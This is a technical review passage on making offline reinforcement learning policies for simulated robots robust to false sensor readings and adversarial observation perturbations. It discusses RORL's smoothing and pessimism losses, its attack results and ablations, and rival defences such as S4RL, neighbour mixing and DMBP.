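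Some of Yang and colleagues' results come close to such a test. On HalfCheetah's medium data, they compared SAC-N and EDAC, each with ten critics. EDAC adds pessimism by making the critics disagree more. Without an attack, SAC-N scored 64.9 and EDAC scored 64.1. Averaged over five attacks with radii up to 0.3, they scored 41.1 and 40.0. Both dropped by about 24 points, so the extra pessimism made almost no difference. The same comparison is uninformative on Walker2d and Hopper, where SAC-N with ten critics was unstable or failed even without an attack.

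They also varied the number of critics in RORL on Walker2d's medium data. More critics generally mean more pessimism. Versions with six, eight and ten critics performed similarly under weak attacks, but the one with ten did considerably better as the attacks grew stronger. Robustness also dropped when they removed RORL's penalty on unfamiliar actions. Both results are the opposite of what would be expected if conservatism made policies fragile. Neither isolates the effect of pessimism completely, because RORL also smooths its networks and a larger ensemble may give steadier estimates.

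A cleaner experiment would set CQL's penalty to zero on data where the resulting baseline scores high enough for an attack to lower it. HalfCheetah's random data would work better for this than Walker2d's medium data, where offline SAC, which is close to CQL without the penalty, scored only 0.9. On HalfCheetah's random data, offline SAC scored 30.5 in the original D4RL tests, and CQL scored 31.3 in Yang and colleagues' comparison, which used a later version of the data. With clean scores this close, a difference under attack would be hard to attribute to anything but the penalty. The attacker would need a newly trained critic for each policy, because changing the penalty also changes the agent's own critic and therefore the strength of any attack that uses it.

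## Combining smoothing with pessimism: the RORL method

Smoothing is an obvious way to try to make offline policies less fragile, whatever the cause of the fragility. Shen and colleagues' SR²L smoothing penalties had already made online agents more robust. RORL (Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning) adapts these penalties to a fixed dataset, where smoothing has a side effect that an online agent could correct by trial and error.

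### How smoothing can restore overestimation

Suppose the data contain two states that differ only in one joint reading, which is 0.00 in the first and 0.05 in the second. The behaviour policy applied a torque of +0.8 in the first state and −0.8 in the second, and both actions have a true value of 80. The data don't include +0.8 in the second state, where its true value is 40 because the robot would stumble. A pessimistic critic estimates that value at 30, so the learned policy avoids the action there.

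Smoothing penalises the difference between the values of the same action at neighbouring observations. For +0.8 the difference is 50, and training can reduce it by lowering the 80 or raising the 30. The Bellman error keeps the 80 from changing much, because the data contain the outcome of that action in the first state. No such data constrain the 30, so training mostly raises it. Once the estimate is close to 80, a small positive error is enough to make the policy choose +0.8 in the second state, and backups then spread the inflated value to earlier states.

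Yang and colleagues expect the problem to be worst at the edge of the data, where smoothing extends the values of the last recorded states into regions the data doesn't cover. An online agent would go there, fail and lower its estimate. RORL instead lowers the estimates in advance, wherever its critics' estimates differ.

### The three losses

RORL starts from SAC-N with ten critics (SAC-10). Each critic is trained on recorded transitions with SAC-N's usual target. RORL adds two terms to the critics' loss and one to the actor's.

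The first is the critic smoothing loss. For a recorded state s, a recorded action a and a nearby observation ŝ, let δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a). The loss is

max over ŝ within ε of s of [ (1 − τ) δ₊² + τ δ₋² ]

where δ₊ equals δ if δ is positive and 0 otherwise, and δ₋ equals δ if δ is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.2, the value that Yang and colleagues use throughout, an upward deviation of 1 costs 0.8 and a downward deviation of 1 costs 0.2. If one neighbour's value is 1 too high and another's is 1.5 too low, they cost 0.8 and 0.45, so training corrects the first. SR²L's symmetric penalty would have corrected the second. But RORL's version still pulls low estimates upwards, at a quarter of the strength with which it pushes high ones down.

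The second term is the uncertainty penalty. The program draws a random observation ŝ near a recorded state, lets the current policy choose an action â for it, and moves each critic's estimate towards

Q(ŝ, â) − λ u(ŝ, â)

where u is the standard deviation across the critics. If three critics estimate 10, 12 and 14, their mean is 12, the squared deviations average 2.67, and u is the square root of that, about 1.63. With λ = 1 the three targets are 8.37, 10.37 and 12.37. PBRL applies the same penalty, but only at recorded states.

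On most Hopper and Walker2d datasets, λ starts high and falls during training. The critics need a strong penalty early on, but keeping it would eventually drive all the values below zero. The full loss for each critic is

(Bellman error)² + β_Q · smoothing loss + β_ood · uncertainty penalty

where the penalty enters as the squared distance to its target.

The third term smooths the policy. The actor minimises

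−min over j of Qⱼ(s, a) + α log π(a|s) + β_P · max over ŝ of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

Here α log π(a|s) is SAC's usual term for encouraging random behaviour, and D measures the difference between two distributions by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by d, D equals d²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.05 in the mean torque gives D = 0.125, and a change of 0.2 gives D = 2. The term containing D is the only one of the three terms that directly limits how the robot reacts to a false reading, because the policy no longer uses the critics once it is trained.

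To find the worst ŝ for either smoothing loss, RORL draws 10 or 20 random observations and keeps the one with the highest loss. A gradient search during training gave very similar results but took more than twice as long.

The weights of these terms differ greatly. β_Q is 0.0001 on the walking robots. In the attack experiments on Walker2d, β_ood is 0.5 and λ falls from 1 to 0.1. If the policy chooses the action whose estimate was 50 too low compared with its neighbour, and the critics disagree by 1.63, the smoothing loss pulls the estimate up with a gradient of 2 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × 50 = 0.002. Even at the lowest λ, the uncertainty penalty pushes it down with a gradient of 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.63 = 0.163, about 80 times as strong. With these settings, RORL is mainly a pessimistic method that also smooths its policy and only very lightly smooths its critics.

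### Scores with correct observations

Yang and colleagues first tested RORL without perturbation, on five D4RL datasets for each of the three robots and with four seeds. RORL averaged 85.7, compared with 74.4 for PBRL, 70.2 for CQL and 50.8 for SAC-10.

EDAC's published results average 82.9, using between 10 and 50 critics depending on the task. With ten critics, the number RORL uses, EDAC averaged 71.2 and was unstable. On Walker2d's expert data it scored 57.8 with a standard deviation of 55.7, so some runs must have failed almost completely. RORL's 14.5-point lead over the ten-critic version therefore shows mainly that RORL needs fewer critics. Its lead over EDAC's published results is 2.8 points, nearly all of it from Walker2d and Hopper.

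So smoothing does not necessarily reduce performance, at least when it is this light. No radius in these runs exceeded 0.01, a hundredth of a standard deviation per reading.

Varying τ on Walker2d's medium data gives the most direct evidence for the trade-off. With τ = 0.5, which penalises upward and downward deviations equally, the policy did worse than with no critic smoothing. With τ = 0.2 it did better. Performance was also poor with τ = 0, which penalises only upward deviations. Training can remove these by raising the value at the recorded state instead of lowering the value next to it, and Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result to overestimates at recorded pairs.

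RORL's record on other tasks is mixed. It ranked in the top two of eight methods on six of the 12 Adroit datasets, which involve a robotic hand. But on expert recordings of the hand moving a ball, it scored 47.8, while plain behaviour cloning scored 101.3. On AntMaze, RORL averaged 65.1 against IQL's 63.0. The version used there had no critic smoothing, gave each critic its own target and added a behaviour-cloning term, so this result is weak evidence about the method described above.

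### Scores under attack

For the attack experiments, Yang and colleagues retrained RORL with larger radii, up to 0.07, so the clean average of 85.7 and the robust scores come from different policies. They attacked each policy at radii from 0 to 0.3, using random noise and both random-search and gradient versions of the action-difference and minimum-Q attacks. They trained all policies on medium data and gave EDAC ten critics.

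| Robot and method | Random noise | Action difference, gradient | Minimum Q, gradient | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, RORL | 94.1 | 56.9 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| Walker2d, EDAC | 95.1 | 37.2 | 35.9 | 59.7 |
| Walker2d, SAC-10 | 48.2 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| HalfCheetah, RORL | 58.6 | 38.0 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| HalfCheetah, EDAC | 59.2 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC-10 | 60.1 | 34.2 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
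| Hopper, RORL | 84.8 | 53.9 | 34.7 | 60.7 |
| Hopper, EDAC | 72.2 | 45.5 | 23.7 | 49.9 |
| Hopper, SAC-10 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.36 | 0.95 |

The Walker2d comparison with EDAC is the strongest evidence for RORL. The two methods do equally well under random noise, so a better gait alone can't explain RORL's average lead of 11.5 points. Its lead is largest under the random-search version of the action-difference attack, where RORL scored 91.0 and EDAC scored 68.3.

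The comparisons with SAC-10 are less useful. On Hopper, SAC-10 scored 0.8 without any attack, so its robust score of 0.95 shows only that it never learned to hop. On Walker2d, its clean score was 46.7 with a standard deviation of 45.3, which suggests that some runs failed.

HalfCheetah is the exception, because SAC-10 works well there. Ten critics were already pessimistic enough on this robot, so Yang and colleagues switched off the uncertainty penalty. RORL on HalfCheetah is therefore SAC-10 with smoothing, and comparing the two is an unusually clean test of smoothing. Smoothing raised the average robust score by 2.5 points, from 41.1 to 43.6. It added between 2.5 and 3.9 points under each targeted attack and lowered the score by 1.5 under random noise. This effect is much smaller than the headline results on the other two robots suggest.

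RORL still performs poorly under large perturbations. Its lead over EDAC on Walker2d increases to 16 points when the robust score weights each perturbation radius in proportion to its rank. But under the gradient version of the minimum-Q attack, RORL's weighted score is only 26.7.

### Random noise and sensor errors

Yang and colleagues cite both sensor errors and attackers as motivation for their work. Of the five tests, random noise is the closest to an ordinary faulty sensor. Under it, EDAC scored slightly higher than RORL on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and SAC-10 also scored slightly higher on HalfCheetah.

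On Hopper, RORL scored 12.6 points more than EDAC under random noise. The two methods' clean scores in the benchmark runs were almost the same, 104.8 and 103.6, so the difference probably reflects greater tolerance of noise. But the claim that conservative smoothing protects against sensor errors is supported by results on only one of the three robots, because on the other two, pessimistic ensembles without smoothing coped with noise about as well as RORL. None of the five tests used a constant sensor bias.

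### What each loss contributes

Yang and colleagues also removed RORL's components one at a time on the Walker2d medium dataset. The table's third column is the average score under the four targeted attacks, and the last column is that average divided by the score under random noise.

| Version | Random noise | Targeted attacks | All five | Targeted / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 65.5 | 71.2 | 70% |
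| No critic smoothing | 92.7 | 62.7 | 68.7 | 68% |
| No policy smoothing | 92.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 | 63% |
| Uncertainty penalty at recorded states only | 74.1 | 47.0 | 52.4 | 63% |
| No uncertainty penalty | 68.4 | 39.4 | 45.2 | 58% |

In this experiment, the pessimistic uncertainty penalty matters most for robustness. Removing it lowers the robust score by 26 points. Applying it only at recorded states, as PBRL does, recovers about 7 of those points, and also applying it at perturbed states recovers the other 19.

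However, much of the 26-point drop occurs because the policy walks worse even when it isn't attacked. Removing the penalty also lowers the score under random noise by about 26 points, and Yang and colleagues report that the clean score drops close to SAC-N's.

The last column roughly corrects for this. After the correction, the penalty still helps, raising the ratio from 58% to 70%, but policy smoothing now appears about as important as applying the penalty at perturbed states. The correction is imperfect because random noise may itself have harmed the weaker versions.

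The penalty changes only the critics, so it is not obvious why it should make the policy more robust. One possible explanation is that the critics use the same weights for all observations, so lowering the value of an unfamiliar action at ŝ also lowers it at the nearby recorded state, where the actor trains. The policy may then settle on actions with high estimated values throughout the neighbourhood. The experiments do not test this explanation.

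Critic smoothing contributes least. Removing it made almost no difference under the action-difference attacks. Its clearest benefit was under the random-search version of the minimum-Q attack, where removing it lowered the score from 71.0 to 62.2. This fits poorly with the original argument that sharp changes in the critic make the policy unstable. If they were the main cause, we would expect smoothing the critic to matter more. A weight larger than 0.0001 might have had more effect, but it would also have strengthened the upward pull on unfamiliar actions.

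### Smoothing without the uncertainty penalty

If most of RORL's benefit comes from the penalty, adding only smoothing to other methods should help less. Yang and colleagues added only smoothing to EDAC on Walker2d's medium data. This made EDAC slightly more robust at radii between 0.2 and 0.3, but it significantly lowered performance over the whole range. They conclude that smoothing without an explicit penalty on unfamiliar states can make a good offline method worse.

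The trial is less decisive than it looks because it used τ = 0.5. RORL did worse with that setting than with no critic smoothing, so the symmetric loss may have caused some of the damage to EDAC. A fairer test would have used τ = 0.2 for both methods.

Smoothing helped IQL only slightly under attack, but it was more useful on AntMaze, where Yang and colleagues searched for suitable weights. It raised IQL's clean score on four of the six tasks, for example from 87.5 to 92.3 on the simplest maze, although the average rose only from 63.0 to 64.0. They suggest that smoothing helps here because the robot earns a reward only at the goal, so sharing values between nearby states spreads information about the goal faster.

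The side effect of smoothing may also harm IQL less, because an inflated value for an unrecorded action can't enter its targets directly, whereas EDAC's targets use whatever action the policy chooses. This could explain why smoothing hurt EDAC and not IQL, but the difference in τ makes it impossible to be sure.

### The theorem for linear environments

Yang and colleagues support RORL with a theorem about how far its policy can fall short of the best one. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features φ(s, a), so that the value of an action is a weighted sum φᵀw. Their analysis follows Jin and colleagues' theory of pessimism, with the penalty

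Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

The matrix Λ measures how much data lies in each direction of the feature space. With a single feature that always equals 1, Λ is the number of transitions, so Γ is β/2 with four transitions and β/3 with nine.

RORL's smoothing loss adds a matrix to Λ, built from the differences in features between recorded states and their neighbours. This makes Λ larger and Γ smaller, so the bound on the loss is tighter than PBRL's. The smoothing loss has the same effect as adding invented data points in which neighbouring states have exactly equal values. It supplies no new outcomes, so whether it reduces uncertainty depends on how close the true values of neighbouring states are.

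The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- For at least one recorded state, the feature differences must span every direction of the feature space.
- The uncertainty penalty must move the estimates for unfamiliar pairs towards their correct Bellman targets. Offline data do not reveal these targets, and the real algorithm uses its own estimates minus the critics' disagreement.
- The smoothing loss in the theorem is symmetric and averages over the neighbours, whereas the real one is asymmetric and uses the worst neighbour.

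Smoothing also introduces an error, because neighbouring states don't have equal values. Yang and colleagues treat this error as approximately zero, on the grounds that the algorithm enforces smoothness.

This step conflicts with the first assumption. The difference in value between two neighbours is the difference in their features multiplied by w. If the feature differences span every direction and none of them changes the value, then w must be zero, and every action in every state has a value of zero. The two conditions can both hold only approximately, so the size of the error matters.

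A one-feature example shows how large it can be. Let every recorded pair have a feature of 1 and a true value of 10, and let the neighbours' features be spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1. Without the uncertainty penalty, the estimate that minimises the sum of squared errors is

10 / (1 + 0.1²/3) ≈ 9.967

The estimate is about 0.033 too low, and more data do not reduce this error, because each new transition adds its own smoothing term. But Γ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of transitions. If β is 10, Γ is about 1 with a hundred transitions and 0.01 with a million. With a million, the error is more than three times Γ, which violates the condition of Jin and colleagues' theorem. A larger β would restore the condition, but the bound might then no longer be tighter than PBRL's.

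Even a repaired proof would not address robustness to perturbed observations. Like Jin and colleagues' guarantee, the theorem assumes correct observations, and the algorithm it analyses has no policy smoothing. At best, the theorem explains why RORL might do well with correct observations.

### Tuning, seeds and the strength of the attacks

Yang and colleagues chose several of RORL's many settings separately for each task. On the ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets, they used eight different schedules for λ, with starting values from 0.1 to 5. They chose further settings for the attack experiments, but kept EDAC's diversity term at a default weight of 1 there. Some of RORL's lead may therefore come from more careful tuning, which would be hard to repeat without a simulator.

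Each robust score also averages only four seeds with ten episodes per seed, and the scores come without standard deviations. On Walker2d's medium data, EDAC with ten critics had a clean score of 87.6 in the benchmark runs but scored 95.1 under random noise in the attack runs. Noise is unlikely to have improved its walking, so differences between runs or settings probably account for the 7.5-point gap. RORL's lead over EDAC on this robot is larger, at 11.5 points, but its 2.5-point lead over SAC-10 on HalfCheetah could be due to chance.

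The minimum-Q attacks used each agent's own critics, and an attack guided by misleading critics can miss a policy's weaknesses. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the critics of RORL and EDAC on Walker2d. At the largest radius, RORL's lead under the random-search attack grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points when both policies were attacked using the same critics. The original comparison had apparently made EDAC look more robust than it was.

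Still, neither set of critics learned specifically to evaluate the policy under attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a newly trained critic made the attack on CQL far more damaging. These experiments did not test RORL against such a critic, or against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which, as Schott and colleagues note, can work without access to the policy's internals, so RORL's worst-case scores could be well below the published ones.

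A smaller experiment usefully tested the robustness of the same policies that had produced the high scores on the clean benchmark. On six datasets, with perturbation radii up to 0.05, RORL kept the highest scores within a certain range of perturbations, and EDAC and SAC-10 usually declined faster. However, the range of perturbations tested was only a sixth of that in the main attack experiments.

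### Training cost

On one graphics card, a thousand training steps on Hopper took 29.6 seconds with RORL, 12.7 with SAC-10, 17.9 with EDAC, 32.4 with CQL and 103.0 with PBRL. At these speeds, the full three million steps take about 25 hours with RORL and 11 with SAC-10. PBRL is slower than RORL partly because of how they were programmed, since Yang and colleagues ran RORL's critics in parallel. After training, RORL needs no more computation than SAC-10 because only the policy runs on the robot.

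Most of the extra training time goes into searching for the worst perturbations. Critic smoothing is the slowest and least useful of the three additions, and Yang and colleagues recommend dropping it when computing power is scarce. Using fewer perturbed observations also saves time. On Walker2d, RORL was less robust with one perturbed observation per state than with 20, but still did far better than SAC-10.

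### Later tests

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024), which shares two authors with RORL, reuses RORL's random-noise and action-difference tests at radii up to 0.5. Its search for damaging observations uses a separately trained IQL policy, however, and an attack designed for one policy will often do less harm to another.

Yang and Xu (2024) warned in *DMBP* that RORL's performance may decline quickly as the noise grows, especially when there are many readings and torques. They were introducing a rival method, and they applied noise to unnormalised observations, so their noise radii are not comparable with RORL's.

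The most informative later result concerns constant sensor bias. In *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) tested agents navigating a large maze while their sensors reported shifted observations. The shift was constant within each episode but changed between episodes, following real-world time series. The table gives average scores over five of these series. DQL is an offline method whose policy is a diffusion model, a type of generative network.

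| Policy | Alone | With forecasts of the shift | With forecasts and state estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 2.8 | 21.6 | 71.9 |
| TD3+BC | 3.0 | 8.9 | 34.4 |
| DQL | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |

On its own, RORL did no better than two methods that aren't designed for robustness. This is understandable because an agent in a maze has to know where it is. Smoothing makes a policy react less to small errors in the agent's position, but it can't help the agent work out which corner it has reached.

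RORL did best by far once a separate system estimated the true state. The estimates still contain errors, which a smoothed policy may tolerate better than the other policies do. RORL may also navigate this maze better when its observations are correct, which would also explain the result. Either way, the result further limits the claim about sensor errors, because a badly calibrated sensor is one of the most common faults in robots.

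No one seems to have published an independent replication of the original attack tests in 2025 or 2026. The most useful replication would tune RORL and EDAC equally carefully, then attack both on the walking robots with newly trained critics.

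## Other defences against perturbed observations

RORL changes the training losses. Other defences change the dataset, the observation before it reaches the policy, or what the policy does once the robot has left familiar states. All of these are called robustness, but they prepare a policy for different events. If a reading shifts from 0.00 to 0.05, either the sensor is wrong and the robot still needs the old action, or the robot has moved and may need a new one. A policy trained for one case may respond wrongly in the other.

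### Adding noise to recorded states

Data augmentation enlarges a dataset with altered copies of its entries. *S4RL* (Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg, 2021) tested seven ways of altering the recorded states while keeping the recorded actions and rewards the same. These include adding small random noise, setting one reading to zero, and mixing a state with its successor. An "adversarial" version moves the state in the direction that changes the critic's value most.

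For each transition, S4RL makes two altered copies of the state and averages the critic's values for them before comparing the result with the target. Suppose the target is 80 and the critic assigns the copies 70 and 90. The average equals the target, so this draw produces no correction, even though the two values differ by 20. In the next draw, the critic could assign 90 to both copies, and training would then correct them. If the values around a recorded state average 80, the expected squared error is half their variance, so reducing the error smooths the critic, but only indirectly. S4RL trains the policy on unaltered states.

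Adding random noise to the observations in CQL raised its average clean score on 12 D4RL datasets from 50.0 to 60.6, and adversarial noise raised it to 61.6. Setting a reading to zero instead lowered the score from 50.0 to 45.3. Sinha and colleagues copied the baseline CQL scores from the D4RL paper, so some of the gain may come from differences in code.

The noise in these experiments had a standard deviation of only 0.0003. When Sinha and colleagues increased it to 0.01 on five simulated robot-arm tasks, S4RL performed worse than plain CQL on four of them. They measured only returns and success rates with correct observations, so their results don't show whether S4RL protects against false ones.

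Yang and colleagues tested that by adding S4RL to PBRL and attacking the policies at radii up to 0.3. S4RL made PBRL slightly more robust on Walker2d's medium data and had little effect on HalfCheetah's. RORL was more robust on both. They attribute the difference to S4RL's indirect smoothing and its lack of a penalty on unfamiliar states. PBRL's pessimism still applies, but it acts at recorded states, and S4RL can raise values right beside them. The combination also lacks policy smoothing, which may matter just as much, since RORL lost more robustness without it than without critic smoothing.

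### Interpolating between neighbours

A second kind of augmentation alters the whole transition. Mixup, a technique from image recognition, creates a new example by interpolating between two random ones. This works badly for joint angles and velocities. A walker with its left leg forward and one with its right leg forward are both in ordinary states, but the state halfway between them may never occur in walking, and the average of their actions may not lead to the average of their next states.

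Suppose the next reading is always the square of the current one. Mixing the readings 0 and 1 in equal parts gives a current reading of 0.5 and a next reading of 0.5, but the true next reading is 0.25. Mixing 0.4 and 0.6 also gives a current reading of 0.5, but the next reading is 0.26, which is almost correct.

Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, therefore mix only near neighbours. One version of their method picks the closer of the states just before and just after the current one in the same trajectory. The other searches the whole dataset for the nearest state. Distance here means the largest difference in any single reading. The invented state is

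s* = s + α (s_near − s)

and the same α mixes the actions, rewards and next states. The program draws α at random between 0 and the distance to the neighbour, with a cap of 0.2 that falls during training. Half of each training batch is recorded data and half is invented.

Because the distance limits α, the invented states lie very close to the recorded ones. If two neighbours are 0.1 apart, α is at most 0.1, and no reading moves by more than 0.01. Even the smallest observation attacks in this field are usually several times that size.

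Gao and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far the environment's behaviour in the augmented data can depart from its real behaviour:

error ≤ ‖(s′, r) − (s′*, r*)‖ + C (δ_s + δ_a)

The first term is the distance between the recorded and invented outcomes. δ_s is the distance between the recorded and invented states, δ_a is the distance between the actions, and C limits how fast outcomes change with either. If the outcomes differ by 0.02, the states by 0.01 and the actions by 0.05, and C is 2, the error is at most 0.14. Most of that comes from the actions, which the neighbour search ignores. In a dataset recorded from two policies, neighbouring states can have very different actions.

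An upper bound can't prove that random mixing is worse, but Gao and colleagues also measured the error directly. They started the simulator from invented Walker2d states, applied the invented actions and compared the simulator's outcomes with the invented ones. Neighbour mixing had a smaller error than Mixup, and the error shrank with α.

Even accurate transitions do not by themselves make a policy robust to false readings. Suppose the recorded torque is 0.2 at a reading of 0.00 and 0.4 at 0.10. With α = 0.1, the policy learns to apply 0.22 at 0.01. That is right if the robot has moved to 0.01, but if it is still at 0.00 and the sensor is off by 0.01, the right torque is 0.2. The method can help against false readings only by making the policy smoother overall. It does not change the conservatism of the underlying algorithm, but it widens the set of states and actions that the algorithm treats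 as familiar.

### Neighbour mixing under noise and attack

Neighbour mixing produced its clearest gains on small datasets. With a tenth of the usual data, it raised the average score of ANQ, an offline method, from 44.1 to about 51.7, while Mixup lowered the score to 32.0. The gains on full datasets were mostly small, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation.

They tested robustness on only one full dataset, HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut TD3+BC's score from 90.8 to 42.2. Nearest-neighbour mixing raised the noisy score to 44.6 and improved IQL and ANQ by 1.0 point each, so most of the loss remained.

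TD3+BC scored 43.5 with S4RL-style noise added to the training states, better than the version that mixes neighbouring time steps. Gao and colleagues set that noise to 0.1, more than 300 times the value in the S4RL paper. Unless the two studies scale their observations very differently, the comparison puts S4RL at a disadvantage.

The attacks used a radius of 0.025 and targeted IQL, which scored 86.8 without an attack. A white-box attacker computes the perturbation from the network under attack, while the black-box attacker here used a different IQL network, trained on HalfCheetah's medium data. PGD and I-FGSM are iterated versions of the single-step attack. The table gives the scores for the longer attacks, in which these two methods take 30 gradient steps.

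| Attack | IQL alone | Neighbours in time | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, single step | 45.1 | 46.8 | 46.0 |
| White-box, PGD | 41.1 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| White-box, I-FGSM | 3.8 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Black-box, single step | 39.5 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Black-box, PGD | 47.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Black-box, I-FGSM | 3.9 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

Every score improves, but most gains are under two points and within the spread between seeds. The largest gain is 10 points, under the black-box I-FGSM attack, where the policy still scores less than a sixth of its clean score.

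The attacks also seem uneven in strength. The single-step attack did more damage with the wrong network than with the right one, which should not happen if the white-box attacker uses its extra information well. PGD and I-FGSM are similar methods, yet PGD left IQL with 41.1 points and I-FGSM left it with 3.8. Some of these attacks were probably much weaker than they could have been, so the I-FGSM rows are the ones to take seriously.

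### Matching clean and perturbed outputs

Nguyen and colleagues treat a perturbed observation as a false reading. They add SR²L's smoothing penalties to offline training one at a time, each weighted by λ. The actor defence smooths the policy, and the critic defence smooths the critic. An attack generates the perturbed observations during training, and in the experiments it took five gradient steps within a radius of 0.05.

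Nguyen and colleagues added the defences to TD3+BC and kept its cloning term. Cloning can conflict with the defence that penalises changes in action between neighbouring states, because it trains the policy to reproduce any such changes in the behaviour policy. The critic defence can inflate the value of unfamiliar actions, and TD3+BC has no uncertainty penalty like RORL's to lower it.

The average score across three robots, three datasets and all the attacks rose from 53 to 57 with the actor defence and to 55 with the critic defence. The undefended policies scored 87 without an attack, so the defences recovered only a small part of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues report gains of 11% and 10%, but their scores imply about 8% and 4%. They also tried five values of λ and reported the best, so even the smaller figures are somewhat optimistic.

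The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table shows averages over the three robots for the medium-replay data.

| Method | Clean | Random noise | Action difference | Minimum Q, own critic | Minimum Q, fresh critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| With actor defence | 34.2 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 18.9 | 17.2 |
| With critic defence | 32.1 | 31.8 | 29.1 | 18.8 | 18.2 |

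Here the actor defence helped against attacks that did little damage, but it scored slightly below the undefended policy under the two attacks that did serious damage.

On the medium-expert data it did much better. Under the minimum-Q attack with the policy's own critic, it raised Walker2d's score from 43.9 to 70.3 and Hopper's from 24.9 to 37.8. But it lowered HalfCheetah's clean score from 91.9 to 66.9, while the critic defence lowered that score to 80.7. HalfCheetah's expert gait is fast, and a policy that reacts less to its readings may be unable to sustain it. On Walker2d, both defences raised the clean score, from 79.1 to 88.1 and 95.6. The undefended runs varied widely, though, so part of the gain may be luck.

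### Reconstructing the true state

The third approach corrects the observation and leaves the policy unchanged. Yang and Xu's method, DMBP, estimates the true state from the distorted observation and passes the estimate to an ordinary offline policy. They object that smooth policies are "overconservative and sensitive to noise scales", meaning that a policy trained to ignore errors of one size may react too little when the readings are accurate and too much when the errors are larger.

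DMBP uses a conditional diffusion model. In training, the program adds random noise to recorded states in many small steps, and a network learns to remove it using the recent history of states and actions. After deployment, DMBP treats each distorted reading as a partly noised state and removes the noise in steps. If the knee was at 28 degrees and the policy has just applied a torque that normally bends it by 2 degrees, a reading of 35 is suspicious, and the estimate should be closer to 30.

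Reconstruction fits well with conservative training because a conservative policy is most reliable on states that resemble its data, and reconstruction returns readings to that region. It becomes dangerous when an unfamiliar reading is correct. If the robot has stumbled to an angle that is absent from the data, a model trained only on recorded states may replace it with a more ordinary angle, and the robot will keep walking when it should catch itself.

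According to Ada and colleagues, DMBP proved robust to Gaussian noise of several strengths, uniform noise, and both the action-difference and minimum-Q attacks. DMBP's published code also includes tests in which some readings are missing, a problem that smoothing was not designed to handle. Yang and Xu's unfavourable results for RORL are harder to interpret because the noise was added to unnormalised observations. The same noise level can then be negligible for one reading and severe for another, whereas RORL's training radii are set on the assumption that the error is equal in every normalised reading.

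### When the reconstruction drifts

DMBP uses its earlier estimates to make later ones, so its errors can accumulate. Suppose, for example, that a simple filter gives a weight of 0.8 to a prediction from its previous estimate and 0.2 to the new reading, and that each prediction adds a new error of 0.1.

- If an old error carries over unchanged, the total error settles at 0.4. Without the readings to correct it, the error would grow by 0.1 at every step.
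- If the robot is falling and the physics amplifies errors by 30% per step, each step multiplies the old error by 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, and the error grows without limit.
- If the sensor has a constant bias, the estimate gradually absorbs it. After ten steps it contains 89% of the bias, even if the predictions are perfect.

DMBP has no such fixed weights, and it may detect when an angle and a velocity contradict each other. But it must still rely on either its predictions or the sensor when they disagree. Yang and Xu address the accumulation of errors with a training objective that covers stretches of a trajectory instead of single states.

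Ada and colleagues used DMBP as a baseline in the maze experiments with shifted sensors. DMBP normally starts from the true initial state, but in the maze the first reading was already shifted, and a straightforward use of DMBP performed poorly. They therefore forecast the shift, subtracted the average forecast from each reading, and then used DMBP to remove the remaining error.

The user also has to choose the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and strength of noise. Too few steps leave the noise in place, and too many erase useful information from the reading. Ada and colleagues tried a range of settings in the test environment and reported the best results. This favoured DMBP, because an engineer whose sensor has just failed doesn't know how bad the failure is.

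DMBP also needs clean training data. *ADG* (2025) points out that DMBP handles only distortions that occur after deployment, and that a model trained on distorted recordings will learn to reproduce the distortions.

Experiments with game-playing agents show that better reconstruction does not always lead to a better score. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) combines a diffusion model with a policy that prepares for the worst of the states the agent might be in. This pessimism concerns the agent's current state rather than untried actions. The diffusion model brought perturbed images closer to the true ones at all three attack strengths. Yet the variant of the method that did better under small perturbations lost performance in Pong under large ones. Because these agents learned online, the result is evidence about reconstruction in general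 rather than DMBP itself.

### Steering back to familiar states

A robot can also reach states outside the data because it has slipped, been pushed or made a mistake. State correction trains the policy to return to states the data covers. SCAS (Mao et al., 2024) adds noise to a recorded state, uses a learned model of the environment to predict where the policy's action would lead from there, and rewards the policy for arriving at the next recorded state. It gives more weight to next states with high values, so the policy learns to return to good states rather than just common ones. This also discourages unfamiliar actions, so SCAS can serve as a form of conservatism on its own.

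The noise in SCAS represents a real displacement, because the prediction starts from the noisy state. The policy therefore learns to correct deviations, which is nearly the opposite of what the actor defence teaches. Suppose a robot should stay at position 0, and its policy has learned to cancel any deviation it observes. If the robot is pushed to 0.1, the policy moves it back to 0. But if the robot is at 0 and its sensor reads 0.1 too high, the policy moves it to −0.1, where the sensor reads 0, and keeps it there for as long as the fault lasts. A policy that ignored small deviations would have kept the robot at 0 despite the faulty sensor, but it would not have corrected the push.

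Mao and colleagues claim robustness to disturbances of the environment, which is different from robustness to perturbed observations. Their results support state correction only as a remedy for unfamiliar states.

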